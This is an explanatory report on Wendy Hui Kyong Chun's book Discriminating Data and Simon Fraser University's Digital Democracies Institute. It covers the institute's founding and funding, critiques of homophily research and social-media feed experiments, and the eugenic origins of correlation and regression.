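# Wendy Hui Kyong Chun's Discriminating Data and the Digital Democracies Institute

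## The book and the institute that developed alongside it

*Discriminating Data: Correlation, Neighborhoods, and the New Politics of Recognition* is a book by the media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun about discrimination in big data and machine learning. MIT Press published it on 2 November 2021. Many critics of these technologies blame bad data, because a program that learns from records of biased decisions goes on to repeat the bias. Chun agrees, but thinks the statistical methods, and the assumptions about human groups that come with them, would still discriminate even with corrected data.

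Chun is also the founding director of the Digital Democracies Institute at Simon Fraser University (SFU) in British Columbia, where researchers from the humanities, social sciences and data sciences study misinformation, online abuse and discriminatory algorithms. The institute predates the book, and its projects use many of the same terms. Both grew out of research that Chun already had under way.

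### Chun and the shape of the book

Chun came to media theory with training in both systems design engineering and literature, and the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Wendy Chun* notes that she "combines and mutates" the two fields in her writing on digital media. Her doctorate, from Princeton, is in English. She then spent almost two decades at Brown University before returning to Canada, according to *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun* (2025), a note by the Berlin arts centre HKW. At SFU she took up a Canada 150 Research Chair, one of the posts the federal government used to recruit researchers from abroad around the country's 150th anniversary. In an interview with Solomun (2023), Chun linked the move and the founding of the institute to political polarization. She said that Canada was not immune from it, and that comparison with the United States ought to make Canadians feel urgency rather than complacency.

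*Discriminating Data* has four numbered chapters, with shorter pieces between them. The first chapter is about correlation and its history in eugenics, and the second is about homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Chun then turns to authenticity and, in the last chapter, to recognition. One of the shorter pieces, "Red Pill Toxicity, or Liberation Envy", moves from the limits of fact-checking to the film *The Matrix*. Chun connects the film's story of escape from a false world with the way dominant groups come to see themselves as oppressed rebels. Homophily gets the most room, with 58 pages between the start of its chapter and the start of the next, though that count includes the short piece "Proxies, or Reconstructing the Unknown".

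The book has mathematical illustrations, with their own list of references at the back. They are by Alex Barnett, who leads the numerical analysis group at the Flatiron Institute's Center for Computational Mathematics in New York, according to the bookseller's entry for *Discriminating Data*. One of them, in the piece on proxies, covers principal component analysis, which takes many measurements of the same people and finds the direction along which the people differ most. If *C* is the table of covariances between the measurements, the first component is the vector *w* of length one that makes *w*ᵀ*Cw* as large as possible. Each person gets a score along *w*, and a few such scores can replace dozens of the original measurements.

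Chun refers to the figure while discussing the five-factor model of personality. She traces the model to psychologists who developed factor analysis, a close relative of the technique, and used it to rank groups by intelligence. The mathematics is useful to her argument because the calculation yields only an axis and a score for each person. Someone has to decide to call the axis "intelligence" or "openness", and a reader who has seen how the axis arises can better ask what justified the name.

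### Prejudice beyond the data

Early in the book, Chun writes that people have embedded prejudice in algorithms' data as well as in their "procedure, prediction, and logic". Her discussion of facial recognition helps to distinguish the data problem from the others. Developers traditionally trained the programs on photographs of Hollywood celebrities and university undergraduates, a narrow sample, and the programs did badly on many other faces. A developer can reduce this fault in the data by collecting more varied photographs. But a police force that treats Black residents unfairly can go on doing so with a more accurate program, and Chun writes that the proposed remedy "will not solve the problem of discriminatory policing".

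Her other examples suggest what she means by procedure, prediction and logic. Procedure includes how developers check a model, usually on past data set aside during training, so a model can pass by reproducing an unjust past. Prediction includes what people do with the output. If a platform decides that certain users are alike and shows them the same material, it may help bring about the behavior it forecast. Logic includes starting assumptions, such as the idea that people naturally connect with those who resemble them.

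On this view, leaving race out of a model does not help, because the model can still use proxies, which are measurable traits that stand in for one that nobody measures directly. A postcode, for example, can stand in for race. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the center of Facebook's 2018 data scandal, claimed to have found many such traits, and took a liking for American cars as a strong sign of a possible Trump voter. Chun goes further and holds that ignoring race amplifies racism. The existence of proxies shows only that a model can still sort people by race after a developer deletes the race column. Whether the deletion makes matters worse depends on what the model predicts and what its users do with the prediction.

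Chun organizes the book around four concepts, one per chapter. Correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together, but does not by itself show that one causes the other. Homophily is people's tendency to form ties with others who resemble them, often summed up as "similarity breeds connection". Authenticity, in Chun's use, is the demand that users consistently be "themselves", which also makes them easier to predict. Recognition means both the identification of people by machines and the political acknowledgment of groups.

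Chun combines these concepts in her account of network neighborhoods. A network neighborhood is the group of users whom a platform treats as similar to a given user and whose behavior it uses to predict that user's. The platform builds one by finding correlations among likes and dislikes, of which the slightly unusual ones are the most useful, since nearly everybody shares the common ones. Homophily is the reason to expect neighbors to behave alike, and authenticity keeps the record of their behavior consistent enough to use. Chun adds that such predictions work "if and when they do", so her argument does not require platforms to predict as well as they advertise.

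Chun says she does not want to condemn correlation and linear regression as inherently eugenicist, although they have roots in eugenics, the movement that sought to "improve" human populations by controlling who had children. In the introduction, *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*, she proposes five steps. Critics should expose how ignoring difference amplifies discrimination, question the default assumptions in algorithms and data structures, and work out when and why predictions succeed. The fourth step is to use existing AI systems to diagnose inequality, treating a discriminatory prediction as evidence of past discrimination. For example, Amazon scrapped hiring software that discriminated against women, but a researcher following this step would want to keep such software for study, without using it on real applicants, as a record of how people had made hiring decisions.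 The last step is to draw on struggles for desegregation and equality to design different algorithms and ways of verifying them.

That fifth step needs engineers, money and partners, which a single author does not have. It is the part of the program that most closely describes the institute.

### The order of events

Chun published an essay on homophily, one of the book's main ideas, in 2018, before the book came out or the institute was founded. In January 2019 she launched the Digital Democracies Group at SFU with funding from her chair. The Group held a three-day conference in Vancouver that May, and in August 2020 Chun applied to turn the Group into an institute.

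The papers are in Simon Fraser University's *Establishment of the Digital Democracies Institute* (2020). The university's planning committee approved the institute on 9 September, and a motion to establish it for five years went to the Senate, the university's academic governing body, the same month. SFU News' *SFU’s Digital Democracies Institute works to advance new technology and cultural democracy* (2020) announced it on 26 October. The book came out just over a year later. (Some profiles give 2019 as the institute's founding date, because they count from the Group.)

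Chun did not name the book in the nine-page application. By itself, this is weak evidence that the two were separate, because applications of this kind deal with governance and money, and a forthcoming monograph might not seem worth mentioning. The two texts also show many signs of common authorship. The application opens by contrasting the hopes of 1990s enthusiasts, who expected the internet to cure everything from racism to citizen apathy, with surveillance, hate speech and disinformation. The book's introduction opens with the same contrast. Both texts also describe online networks in the language of segregation and look to Indigenous knowledge for alternatives.

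The best explanation is that Chun was developing one body of ideas and writing it up in two forms. *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun*, a profile from the Social Science Research Council, supports this. The council is an American research organization that had helped to fund the Group. The profile seems to date from 2021, since it says the book "will be out this year". By then the institute had added a fourth research stream, "Discriminating Data: Neighbourhoods, Individuals and Proxies", to the three in the application. So the book became part of the institute's program shortly before publication.

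The institute was in any case a much larger undertaking than the book. Chun's application named 23 SFU researchers, 21 from elsewhere and 19 partner organizations, among them the AI Now Institute in New York, the Oxford Internet Institute and a division of Intel. It put the funding already in hand at $3.669 million. The itemized grants include:

- $545,000 from the Canada 150 Research Chairs program
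- $503,483 from the UK-Canada AI Initiative
- $225,223 from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council
- $50,000 from the federal heritage department
- $725,000 from an infrastructure fund, for shared research computing and workspace

These come to a little over $2 million. The application gives no breakdown of the other $1.6 million or so.

### What the streams took from the book's ideas

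The institute's work overlaps most clearly with the book in "Desegregating Network Neighborhoods", which the Social Science Research Council summarizes as work against homophily across platforms. One article from the institute's research on this subject is *Living In/difference; or, How to Imagine Ambivalent Networks* (Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan, 2021). Carina Albrecht was a doctoral student at the institute, and Laura Kurgan directs the Center for Spatial Research at Columbia University, one of the partners in the application. They and Chun went back to the archive of the housing study that the term homophily comes from and asked how its residents had managed to live with difference. The article's title is almost the same as that of the book's coda, "Living in Difference". It would be wrong to call the article an application of the book, since both appeared in the same year and Albrecht and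 Kurgan did not write the book.

The "Beyond Verification: Authenticity and the Spread of Mis/disinformation" stream corresponds to the book's chapter on authenticity. Chun argues there that fact-checking matters but lags behind rumor, which spreads quickly and often in private, and she proposes treating the pairing of misinformation with authenticity as a basic feature of the problem. The stream has a similar starting point. Ketter (2020) reported in *Digital Democracies Institute receives grant to combat fake news* that Amy Harris, the institute's research coordinator, described the aim as exploring "how authenticity is created". Researchers would examine what makes a story, or the person passing it on, seem genuine, rather than whether the story is true. The partners were Goodly Labs, an American non-profit, and the Infoscape lab at what was then Ryerson University in Toronto.

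"From Hate to Agonism: Fostering Democratic Exchange Online" fits the book less closely. In political theory, agonism is conflict between opponents who accept each other's right to take part. The stream has something in common with the political side of recognition, and with Chun's account of polarized networks, in which platforms connect people into angry clusters. Its main planned product, however, was software. In 2020 the Group was developing a "Responsible AI system" (the application's term) to support counter-speech, which means replying to abuse instead of deleting it, and Chun promised to release the code openly. The partners included the text-analysis group at the University of Sheffield in Britain, which runs the GATE software. The researchers planned educational programs with Vancouver's public library and the schools in nearby Surrey.

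A machine-learning tool for turning hostile exchanges into productive ones is only just compatible with the book, and may surprise its readers, because Chun complains in the introduction about people who seek technological solutions to political problems. Her objection is to technology that deals with abuse by pretending that differences between people do not exist, and she calls for new algorithms in her fifth step. Whether a counter-speech system meets that standard would depend on whose speech it treats as hostile and on who decides, which cannot be determined from the aim stated in a grant application.

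The stream that shares its title with *Discriminating Data* is about the place of race, gender, class and sexuality in big data, and it covers correlation and proxies. It is the only one of the four streams whose connection to the book is obvious.

### Data Fluencies

The institute received its largest known grant after the book was published. In July 2022 the Mellon Foundation, an American funder of the arts and humanities, gave it $6.22 million for a project on what Chun calls data fluencies, as Mann (2022) reported in *SFU Digital Democracies Institute receives $6.22 million funding*. This was well over the total the Group had raised by 2020. Chun leads the project, which the publisher Urbanomic's profile *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun* describes as combining the interpretive traditions of the arts and humanities with critical work in the data sciences. The project aims to help people respond to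 data creatively and resist it where they choose.

The book may have helped win the Mellon grant, but the foundation and the Group were in contact before the book was published. Mellon accepts proposals by invitation only, and Chun reported in August 2020 that the foundation had invited the Group to submit a prospectus.

The book's influence, or at least its author's, is visible in the ideas behind a data-literacy project listed by the University of Kentucky. SFU funded the project with US$501,393 from July 2022 to August 2024, and the subject and starting date make it very likely that this was a share of the Mellon money. The project summary includes the warning that automated discrimination could "make the future repeat—rather than learn from—past mistakes". Chun makes the same argument in nearly the same words in the book's introduction, where she accuses technology companies of automating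 the mistakes of a discriminatory past when they should be repairing them.

Some of the institute's work does not come from Chun's ideas, as she intended. One stated reason for creating the institute was to start research streams led by other SFU researchers, with a target of at least two new streams in the first five years. The application's examples were Indigenous epistemologies and "Cyberwar and the Struggle for the Post-American Internet". The second has a successor in Cyberwar Topologies, now one of the institute's main projects. Crediting *Discriminating Data* with such work because it happens at the institute would overstate the book's influence.

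### The institute in 2025 and 2026

The institute's first five-year term ended in 2025, and it appears to have won a second. Simon Fraser University's *Centres and Institutes Annual Reports* (2025) lists it under a motion for five-year renewals in the planning committee's papers for 5 November 2025. The Senate received the renewal applications "for information" on 1 December, according to the university's *Senate Summary* (2025). This fits the usual procedure, in which the committee itself approves renewals, as it did for the five-year terms of a group of other centres and institutes in 2020, according to a Simon Fraser University paper. Neither the agenda nor the Senate summary gives the committee's vote, but the university's *Institutes, Centres & Facilities* still listed the institute in June 2026, which would be odd if its renewal had failed.

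The most recent dated records, from Simon Fraser University's *Centres and Institutes Annual Reports* (2024) and HKW (as of September 2025), still list Chun as director. The 2020 application set her inaugural term at five years, after which the steering committee elects a director for three, so the renewal coincided with a decision about the leadership.

It is less clear how the institute replaced the chair's money, and these records don't identify a successor to the chair as a source of core funding. In 2020 Chun expected her existing grants and the funds SFU had committed to support the chair to cover a project coordinator and the directors' teaching relief for five years. After that she planned to ask SFU to support these roles as part of a large federal partnership grant. HKW still referred to her by the Canada 150 title in September 2025. On its 2026 homepage the institute thanks the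 Canada 150 program alongside SFU, Mellon and five other sources, without dates or amounts, and the list seems to include grants that have ended. Mellon was the biggest later funder, but it paid for a particular project.

The same homepage still lists Beyond Verification, From Hate to Agonism and Data Fluencies, which has four subprojects ranging from research tools to public education. Newer additions are Imaginative Methods and a project on media, infrastructure and the environment. "Desegregating Network Neighborhoods" and the stream that shared the book's title are no longer on the front page and have probably moved to the section for past projects. Of the book's four organizing concepts, only authenticity still has a current stream plainly devoted to it.

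## Homophily: do networks find segregation or produce it?

Chun accepts that friends tend to resemble each other, but she objects to how network science has used this fact. She argues that researchers turned a finding from one segregated housing project into a rule about people in general, and that platforms that follow the rule now produce the segregation they seem to discover. Her history is well supported. Her claim about what platforms cause is harder to establish, and experiments published in 2025 and 2026 support only part of it.

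### The Pittsburgh study

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton introduced the word "homophily" in a 1954 essay, "Friendship as Social Process". Much of their evidence came from Addison Terrace, a public housing project in Pittsburgh that they called Hilltown, where about half the residents were Black and half were white. In the late 1940s a Columbia University team interviewed one member of almost every household there, asking more than a hundred questions over about four hours. Merton directed the research, and Patricia Salter West and Marie Jahoda seem to have led the fieldwork.

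Lazarsfeld and Merton based their argument about shared values on the answers to just three questions. They asked residents who their three closest friends were, whether Black and white people should live together in housing projects, and whether the Black and white residents of Addison Terrace got along. They classed white residents as liberal if they favored mixed housing and thought the two groups got along, illiberal if they opposed it and thought the groups did not get along, and ambivalent if they opposed it but conceded that the groups got along. *Homophily* (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2019), which Chun co-wrote, reports that 34% of the white residents were liberal, 45% ambivalent and 21% illiberal.

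Lazarsfeld and Merton then compared the friendships residents reported with the number expected if attitudes made no difference. Liberals chose other liberals 43% more often than expected, and illiberals chose other illiberals 30% more often. Liberals chose illiberals 53% less often than expected, and illiberals chose liberals 39% less often. Ambivalents showed no tendency either way. Lazarsfeld and Merton called this pattern value homophily, and contrasted it with status homophily, which is friendship between people of the same race, sex or social position. They argued that value homophily drove status homophily.

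They published the percentages without the counts, which they promised to include in a longer report that was never published. Albrecht and colleagues worked from that report and its tables, which are among Merton's papers at Columbia. Of the four percentages, only the liberals' preference for other liberals has a larger count behind it, and the other three rest on fewer than fifteen friendships each. The illiberals' 30%, for example, comes from 12 friendships. Chance would give about 9 on average, and 12 or more about one time in five. The two shortfalls are harder to judge, because the counts would also be small if liberals and illiberals really did avoid each other. Merton, West and Jahoda thought the numbers too small for reliable estimates.

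Lazarsfeld and Merton also left out the Black residents. Since 88% of them were liberal, there were too few ambivalents and illiberals to compare. Albrecht and colleagues reply that the Black residents' tables included 28 friendships in which a liberal chose an ambivalent and 22 the other way round, more than some of the white counts that Lazarsfeld and Merton did use. The exclusion also hid a problem for their theory. If shared values explained who befriended whom, white liberals should have had many Black friends, because nearly nine in ten of their Black neighbors agreed with them about housing. In fact almost all of the closest friendships were within one race. Albrecht and colleagues take this, reasonably, as a sign that people sorted by race whatever their values. (Lazarsfeld and Merton did mention in a footnote that less intimate relations across race were numerous.)

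Albrecht and colleagues write that the white ambivalents "disappeared" as well, but this is true only of Lazarsfeld's half of the essay. Merton's half includes them in the results. Lazarsfeld tried to describe friendship as a process over time, and he treated ambivalence as a passing stage. He supposed that people find agreement rewarding and disagreement frustrating, so a friendship between a liberal and an illiberal either ends or changes somebody's mind. By that logic, an ambivalent resident eventually has to pick a side. Lazarsfeld had no observations of anyone doing so, because the team had interviewed each resident only once. He was assuming a lot about the largest group of white residents, who also made up 56% of the friends illiberals named, according to Kurgan and colleagues.

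Albrecht and colleagues suggest that ambivalence and indifference let the residents live as neighbors. They note that 60% of respondents thought race relations had stayed about the same since they moved in, and another 30% thought relations were improving. These answers are evidence against the project splitting into camps, but a resident who thinks relations are "about the same" need not be indifferent to them. The record of who befriended whom is also lost, and their maps of ambivalence in the network assign friendships at random, so the maps can illustrate the idea but cannot test it.

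The unpublished report most undermines how later researchers used the word "homophily." In it, Merton, West and Jahoda wrote that homophily is "not a fixed tendency" and appears in special circumstances that make people parochial. By contrast, Albrecht and colleagues quote a leading network science textbook, by David Easley and Jon Kleinberg, that describes racially uniform city neighborhoods as one of homophily's most visible effects. They object that this leaves out redlining and the other government-backed policies that made it almost impossible for Black families to buy homes. The objection is good, but it concerns what explains the pattern. Researchers have since found that friends are alike in many other settings, and those findings do not depend on the Pittsburgh numbers.

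### From similar users to a "goal"

Chun's causal claim depends on how recommendation works. In the textbook method, a film service that wants to know whether a user, say Ana, will like a film she has not seen goes through these steps:

1. It keeps a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, filled with ratings.
2. It compares Ana's row with everyone else's, over the films both have rated, and gives each pair a similarity score, often a correlation.
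3. It picks out the most similar users who have rated the new film. These are Ana's neighborhood.
4. It works out how far each neighbor rated the film above or below that neighbor's usual rating, averages these differences with more weight on the most similar neighbors, and adds the result to Ana's own usual rating.
5. It shows Ana the films with the highest predictions and enters her reactions in the table.

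Suppose Ana's usual rating is 3. Two neighbors she has never met rated the film above their own usual ratings, one with a similarity of 0.9 by 1.5 points and the other with a similarity of 0.6 by 0.5. Ana's predicted rating is 3 + (0.9 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 4.1. Large platforms now mostly use more complicated models, but these also predict one user's behavior from that of users with similar records.

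The fifth step is where a prediction can help to bring itself about, because Ana can only react to what the service shows her.

In her interview with Solomun, Chun concludes that "polarization is a technical goal not an error". By polarization she means here the sorting of people into separate audiences, which would continue even if engineers fixed every bug in the system. Platforms have too little data on any one person, so they use proxies to sort users into clusters, which often line up with race, gender or sexuality. In her example, liking the hip-hop group Wu-Tang Clan allegedly marks a user as a straight man.

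This is a fair description of the sorting, but "goal" is too strong. A company usually wants a correct prediction or a click, and clusters are useful only for getting one. The five steps also don't require one neighborhood to dislike another. A service can keep jazz listeners apart from gardeners for years without any ill feeling between them.

Chun's separate account of the ill feeling is more original. Researchers usually explain homophily by the comfort people feel with others like themselves. Chun compares online groups to iron filings around a magnet. The filings at one pole repel each other, but their attraction to the opposite pole keeps them packed together. In the same way, she argues, people who anger each other can form "agitated clusters of comforting rage", held together by hatred of something else. Someone can then join several such clusters into a majority. She mentions that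 COVID-19 denial drew on existing groups of conspiracy theorists, climate change deniers and people who distrusted government.

As evidence against the idea that similarity brings comfort, Chun cites the testimony of Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, that the site became more toxic after the company changed the feed to favor friends and family. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same change gave more weight to comments and reshares, which could have raised the toxicity regardless of who was connected to whom. A network scientist could also answer that people who share a hatred are alike in that respect, so the cluster is still homophilous. That is true, but it supports part of Chun's argument, because if the tie depends on an enemy, a researcher who records only how the members resemble each other will miss why they stay together.

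### Choice and opportunity

Network scientists accused of assuming homophily can reply that they measure it. In *Estimating Homophily in Social Networks Using Dyadic Predictions*, Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2021) define it as the average share of a person's ties that go to members of the same group. If one member has one in-group friend out of two, and another has two out of three, the pair's score is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2, or 7/12.

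A raw share can mislead, because members of a large group will have mostly internal ties even if everyone picks friends at random. The sociologists Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and James Cook, whose 2001 review of the field Chun criticizes, therefore separate baseline homophily, which follows from who is available, from any homophily beyond it. A common formula for the excess is

(*H* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

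where *H* is the in-group share of ties and *p* is the group's share of the population. Suppose a group is 70% of a population and 85% of its members' ties are internal. The excess is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5. Random choice would give 70% and complete separation would give 100%, and the group is halfway between them.

Someone has to choose *p*, though. If members of the group meet most of their potential friends at a workplace where the group makes up 80% of the staff, the same 85% gives an excess of only 0.25.

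At Addison Terrace, an extreme case, the "checkerboard" plan put Black and white families in separate buildings, except for one building that separated them by floor. Women accounted for three-quarters of the friendships the team analyzed, and they made most of their friends in or near their own building. If the pool of potential friends is the whole project, a white resident with only white friends scores 1, which looks like a total preference for white friends. If the pool is an all-white building, the formula gives zero divided by zero, because there were no Black residents to choose. So the method separates choice from opportunity only as well as the researcher knows the opportunities, and at Addison Terrace the housing plan had fixed many of those in advance.

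Even a correct excess of 0.5 does not explain people's choices. The number would be the same whether members of the group preferred each other or outsiders had turned them away. Members may also have met through mutual friends. Kurgan and colleagues illustrate this last possibility with triadic closure, the tendency of two people with a friend in common to become friends. Facebook encourages this by suggesting friends of friends. In a network that is already divided, most friends of friends are on the same side, so the suggestions help keep it divided even if nobody cares which side a new friend is on.

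Homophily is harder to measure online, because researchers often have to infer users' race or party from names and posts. Berry and colleagues showed that the errors for connected people tend to be correlated, which distorts the estimate of homophily. They report that two models that classify individuals almost equally well can have average biases of 2.5% and 7.5% when used to estimate homophily. They propose sampling connected pairs and classifying each pair directly.

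### Experiments on feeds

Measurement alone cannot show whether a platform produces segregation that would not otherwise exist. Experiments can, but it matters which outcome they examine, because segregated ties, hostility toward the other side, and extreme policy opinions can each change without the others. People have segregated ties when they mostly follow their own side. Political scientists call hostility toward the other side affective polarization, and often measure it by asking people to rate the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

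Chun's claim is primarily about ties, and a simulation challenges it most directly. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a minimal platform with 500 users, simulated by the language model GPT-4o-mini and based on respondents to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users posted, reposted and followed each other. On average over five runs, about 92% of links stayed within a party (−0.84 on an index from −1, where every link stays within a party, to 1, where every link crosses party lines).

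Larooij and Törnberg conclude that echo chambers can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic platform does not quite show this, since half of each user's feed was heavily reposted material from accounts the user did not follow. But when they replaced the popular posts with recent ones, the ties stayed about as partisan. The most effective of their six interventions, which promoted empathetic and well-reasoned posts, moved the index only to −0.74. These results are good evidence that ties in the model can segregate without engagement-based ranking. They are weaker evidence about people, because the language model learned from writing by people who already lived with partisan media, and its Republicans and Democrats may be stereotypes.

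A later validation exercise gives the method some support. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 13,835 simulated users responded to extra news posts in the same direction as people had in a comparable experiment. But engaging with news differs from choosing whom to follow.

The best evidence that a real algorithm changes ties comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Among those who started on the chronological feed and shared whom they followed, 11.7% of the people switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological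 feed. The switch also shifted opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but had no detectable effect on partisanship or hostility toward the other party.

This supports Chun's argument, because the algorithm changed whom people chose to follow. But it did not simply match people with others who shared their politics, since conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds, compared with 5.4% in their chronological ones. New follows of conservative accounts make Republicans' ties more segregated but Democrats' ties less segregated, so the result does not show that the network as a whole became more divided.

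Moving people in the other direction, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps to explain some well-known null results from Meta's platforms. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with the company gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, and in a separate experiment they reduced the prominence of like-minded sources. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarized attitudes, according to the papers the researchers published in 2023. The results count against the idea that a segregated feed keeps hostility going from day to day. They say less about how the divisions began, since people go on following the accounts an algorithm once led them to. (People who choose a chronological feed may also just react differently from other users, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge.)

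Changing the content of the feed has had more effect on hostility. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 X users install a browser extension for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). They counted a political post as polarizing if a language model found in it at least four of eight kinds of partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitude. After three days of normal use, the extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer of the posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). *Science* published the experiment as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters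 affective polarization* (2025).

Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling. That is a lot for one week, but both intervals come close to zero, and a larger, longer trial found smaller effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several rankings, meant to improve political exchange, on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. On average, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, a very small amount, and narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 degrees.

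Neither team changed whom the participants followed. So hostility can fall, at least a little, while ties stay as segregated as before. This fits Chun's remarks about shared hatred better than her argument about homophily. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on X, and the polarizing posts drew no more engagement than other political posts. If that holds in larger samples, X could do without much of this hostility and lose little engagement, and it would be hard to call hostility a technical goal.

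None of these experiments settles whether platforms find segregation or produce it, because the human participants arrived with networks that platforms had already helped to build. In a better test, a platform would randomly give some new users suggestions based on similar users, give others suggestions from a politically mixed pool, and give the rest no suggestions. After several months, researchers would compare the groups' hostility, opinions, and in-group share of ties, including how far that share exceeded the in-group share of what the platform had shown each person. If ties were equally segregated in all three groups, platforms would mostly be finding a division that people bring with them. If only the users given similarity-based suggestions ended up segregated, Chun would be right that platforms produce segregation, and if those users also grew more hostile, she would be right about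 much more of her argument. A mixed result seems most likely, and the gap between the groups would then measure how much the platform adds.

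## Correlation, eugenics and "predicting the past"

Recommendation systems often measure similarity with the Pearson correlation coefficient, and Chun writes that its continuing use "points to the enduring legacy of eugenics". She argues that eugenicists developed such tools and built into them the idea that what matters about people does not change. She also objects to the way developers test models, because a model can score well by repeating unjust decisions. The history is largely right but is not enough to support the conclusion she draws from it. Her objection to testing is stronger, and it does not depend on the tools' origins.

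### What Galton, Pearson and Fisher did with the tools

The correlation coefficient, *r*, is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations:

*r* = cov(*x*, *y*) / (*s*ₓ*s*ᵧ)

To get the covariance, a researcher multiplies each person's distance from the average on *x* by their distance from the average on *y*, then averages the products. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, which measure spread, gives *r*, which has no units and lies between −1 and 1. Suppose three people score 1, 2 and 3 on one test and 2, 4 and 3 on another. The covariance is 1/3, each standard deviation is √(2/3), and *r* is 0.5.

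Linear regression predicts *y* from *x* using the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is *r* × *s*ᵧ/*s*ₓ, so the line for the three test-takers is *y* = 2 + 0.5*x*.

Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word "eugenics", came to these ideas by asking why very tall parents have children who are tall, but less so. He found that the children's drift back toward the average was proportional to the parents' distance from it, as Literary Hub's *From Eugenics to Targeted Advertising* recounts. If *r* is 0.5 and both generations vary equally, parents 10 cm above average have children who are 5 cm above average. The drift was a problem for Galton, who hoped to improve the population by breeding from exceptional people.

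Galton first attributed the pattern to the influence of more distant ancestors. Then he noticed that it also held in reverse, since very tall children had parents who were closer to average height. Ancestry could not explain that, so he dropped the causal theory and kept the "co-relation", according to Clayton's *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics* (2024).

Karl Pearson, Galton's protégé, used correlation to argue for policy. In a 1904 article he reported that teachers' ratings of siblings' mental traits were about as strongly correlated as siblings' heights or eye colors. He took this to show that the mental traits were inherited, and called for a change in "the relative fertility of the good and the bad stocks". In a 1910 lecture, Pearson compared correlations of 0.43 to 0.65 between siblings' physical traits with correlations of 0.00 to 0.11 between such things as a father's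 wages and a child's weight. According to *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics* (Magnello, 1999), he concluded that environment had less than a fifth of the influence of heredity. This doesn't follow, because siblings share a home as well as parents, so their resemblance can come from either. A father's wages are also only one crude measure of a child's surroundings.

Ronald Fisher, who succeeded Pearson as professor of eugenics at University College London, developed linear discriminant analysis. The analyst starts with groups whose members already have labels, and looks for the weighted sum of measurements that makes this ratio as large as possible:

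(difference between the group averages)² / (variance within the groups)

Suppose two groups average 10 and 14 on one measurement, with a standard deviation of 2 inside each group. On another, they average 10 and 16, with a standard deviation of 6. The second gap is wider, but the first measurement separates the groups better, because the squared gap divided by the squared standard deviation is 4²/2² = 4 for the first and 6²/6² = 1 for the second.

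In a podcast interview, The Good Robot's *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun on Facebook ‘Friendship’ and Predicting the Future* (2022), Chun objected that the method presumes the groups and then "recognizes" a difference the analyst has already drawn. She is right about the calculation, which will produce a boundary between almost any two labeled groups, however arbitrary. But the labels need not be arbitrary. Fisher's best-known example used species of iris, which botanists had good reasons to tell apart.

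### Does the origin matter?

In the same interview, Chun said that eugenicists built their tools "on the understanding that certain traits were unchangeable". She suggested that the future feels closed today because people still use tools meant to close it. As in the book, she denied that everyone who uses statistics is a eugenicist. The book lists differences between eugenics and data analytics, such as a shift in focus from the nation to the network neighborhood. But Chun also writes there that correlation "contains within it the seeds of manipulation", which suggests that the fault is part of the method.

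The usual reply is that a method's origin does not determine its later use. One biostatistics textbook, in the chapter *The Eugenics History of Statistics*, teaches the history but adds that the methods "remain mathematically valid and useful". Clayton disagrees, arguing that people easily mistake correlation for causation "because it was made that way intentionally". Fisher's career suggests otherwise, because he interpreted the same mathematics differently when his purpose changed. He treated a correlation between mothers' and daughters' numbers of children as "unequivocal confirmation" that fertility was inherited. Later, as a paid advocate for the tobacco industry, he insisted that the correlation between smoking and cancer did not prove a cause.

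Historians also disagree about how far eugenics drove the mathematics. Donald MacKenzie held that Pearson's school had used one of its characteristic techniques, a correlation for yes-or-no data, mainly for eugenics. Magnello disagreed, arguing that eugenics did not drive Pearson's mathematics and that his statistics owed most to the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon. Pearson ran separate biometric and eugenics laboratories, and took over the eugenics laboratory in 1907 as a favor to Galton. Its staff relied mainly on family pedigrees and actuarial death rates, with correlation as a supplement.

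Magnello's separation is too clean. Pearson's 1904 article, with its advice about fertility, appeared in his statistical journal, *Biometrika*, three years before he took charge of the eugenics laboratory. In a 1912 lecture, which the course slides *Statistics and eugenics* quote, Pearson said that showing how Darwinism applied to human problems had for many years been the "raison d'etre of my statistical work". He may have said this to please his audience, since the lecture was part of a eugenics series, but it does not sound as if he was involved only as a favor. Clayton overstates the opposite case by writing that the chair of eugenics was Pearson's only academic appointment at the college. Pearson had already held its chair of applied mathematics for 27 years.

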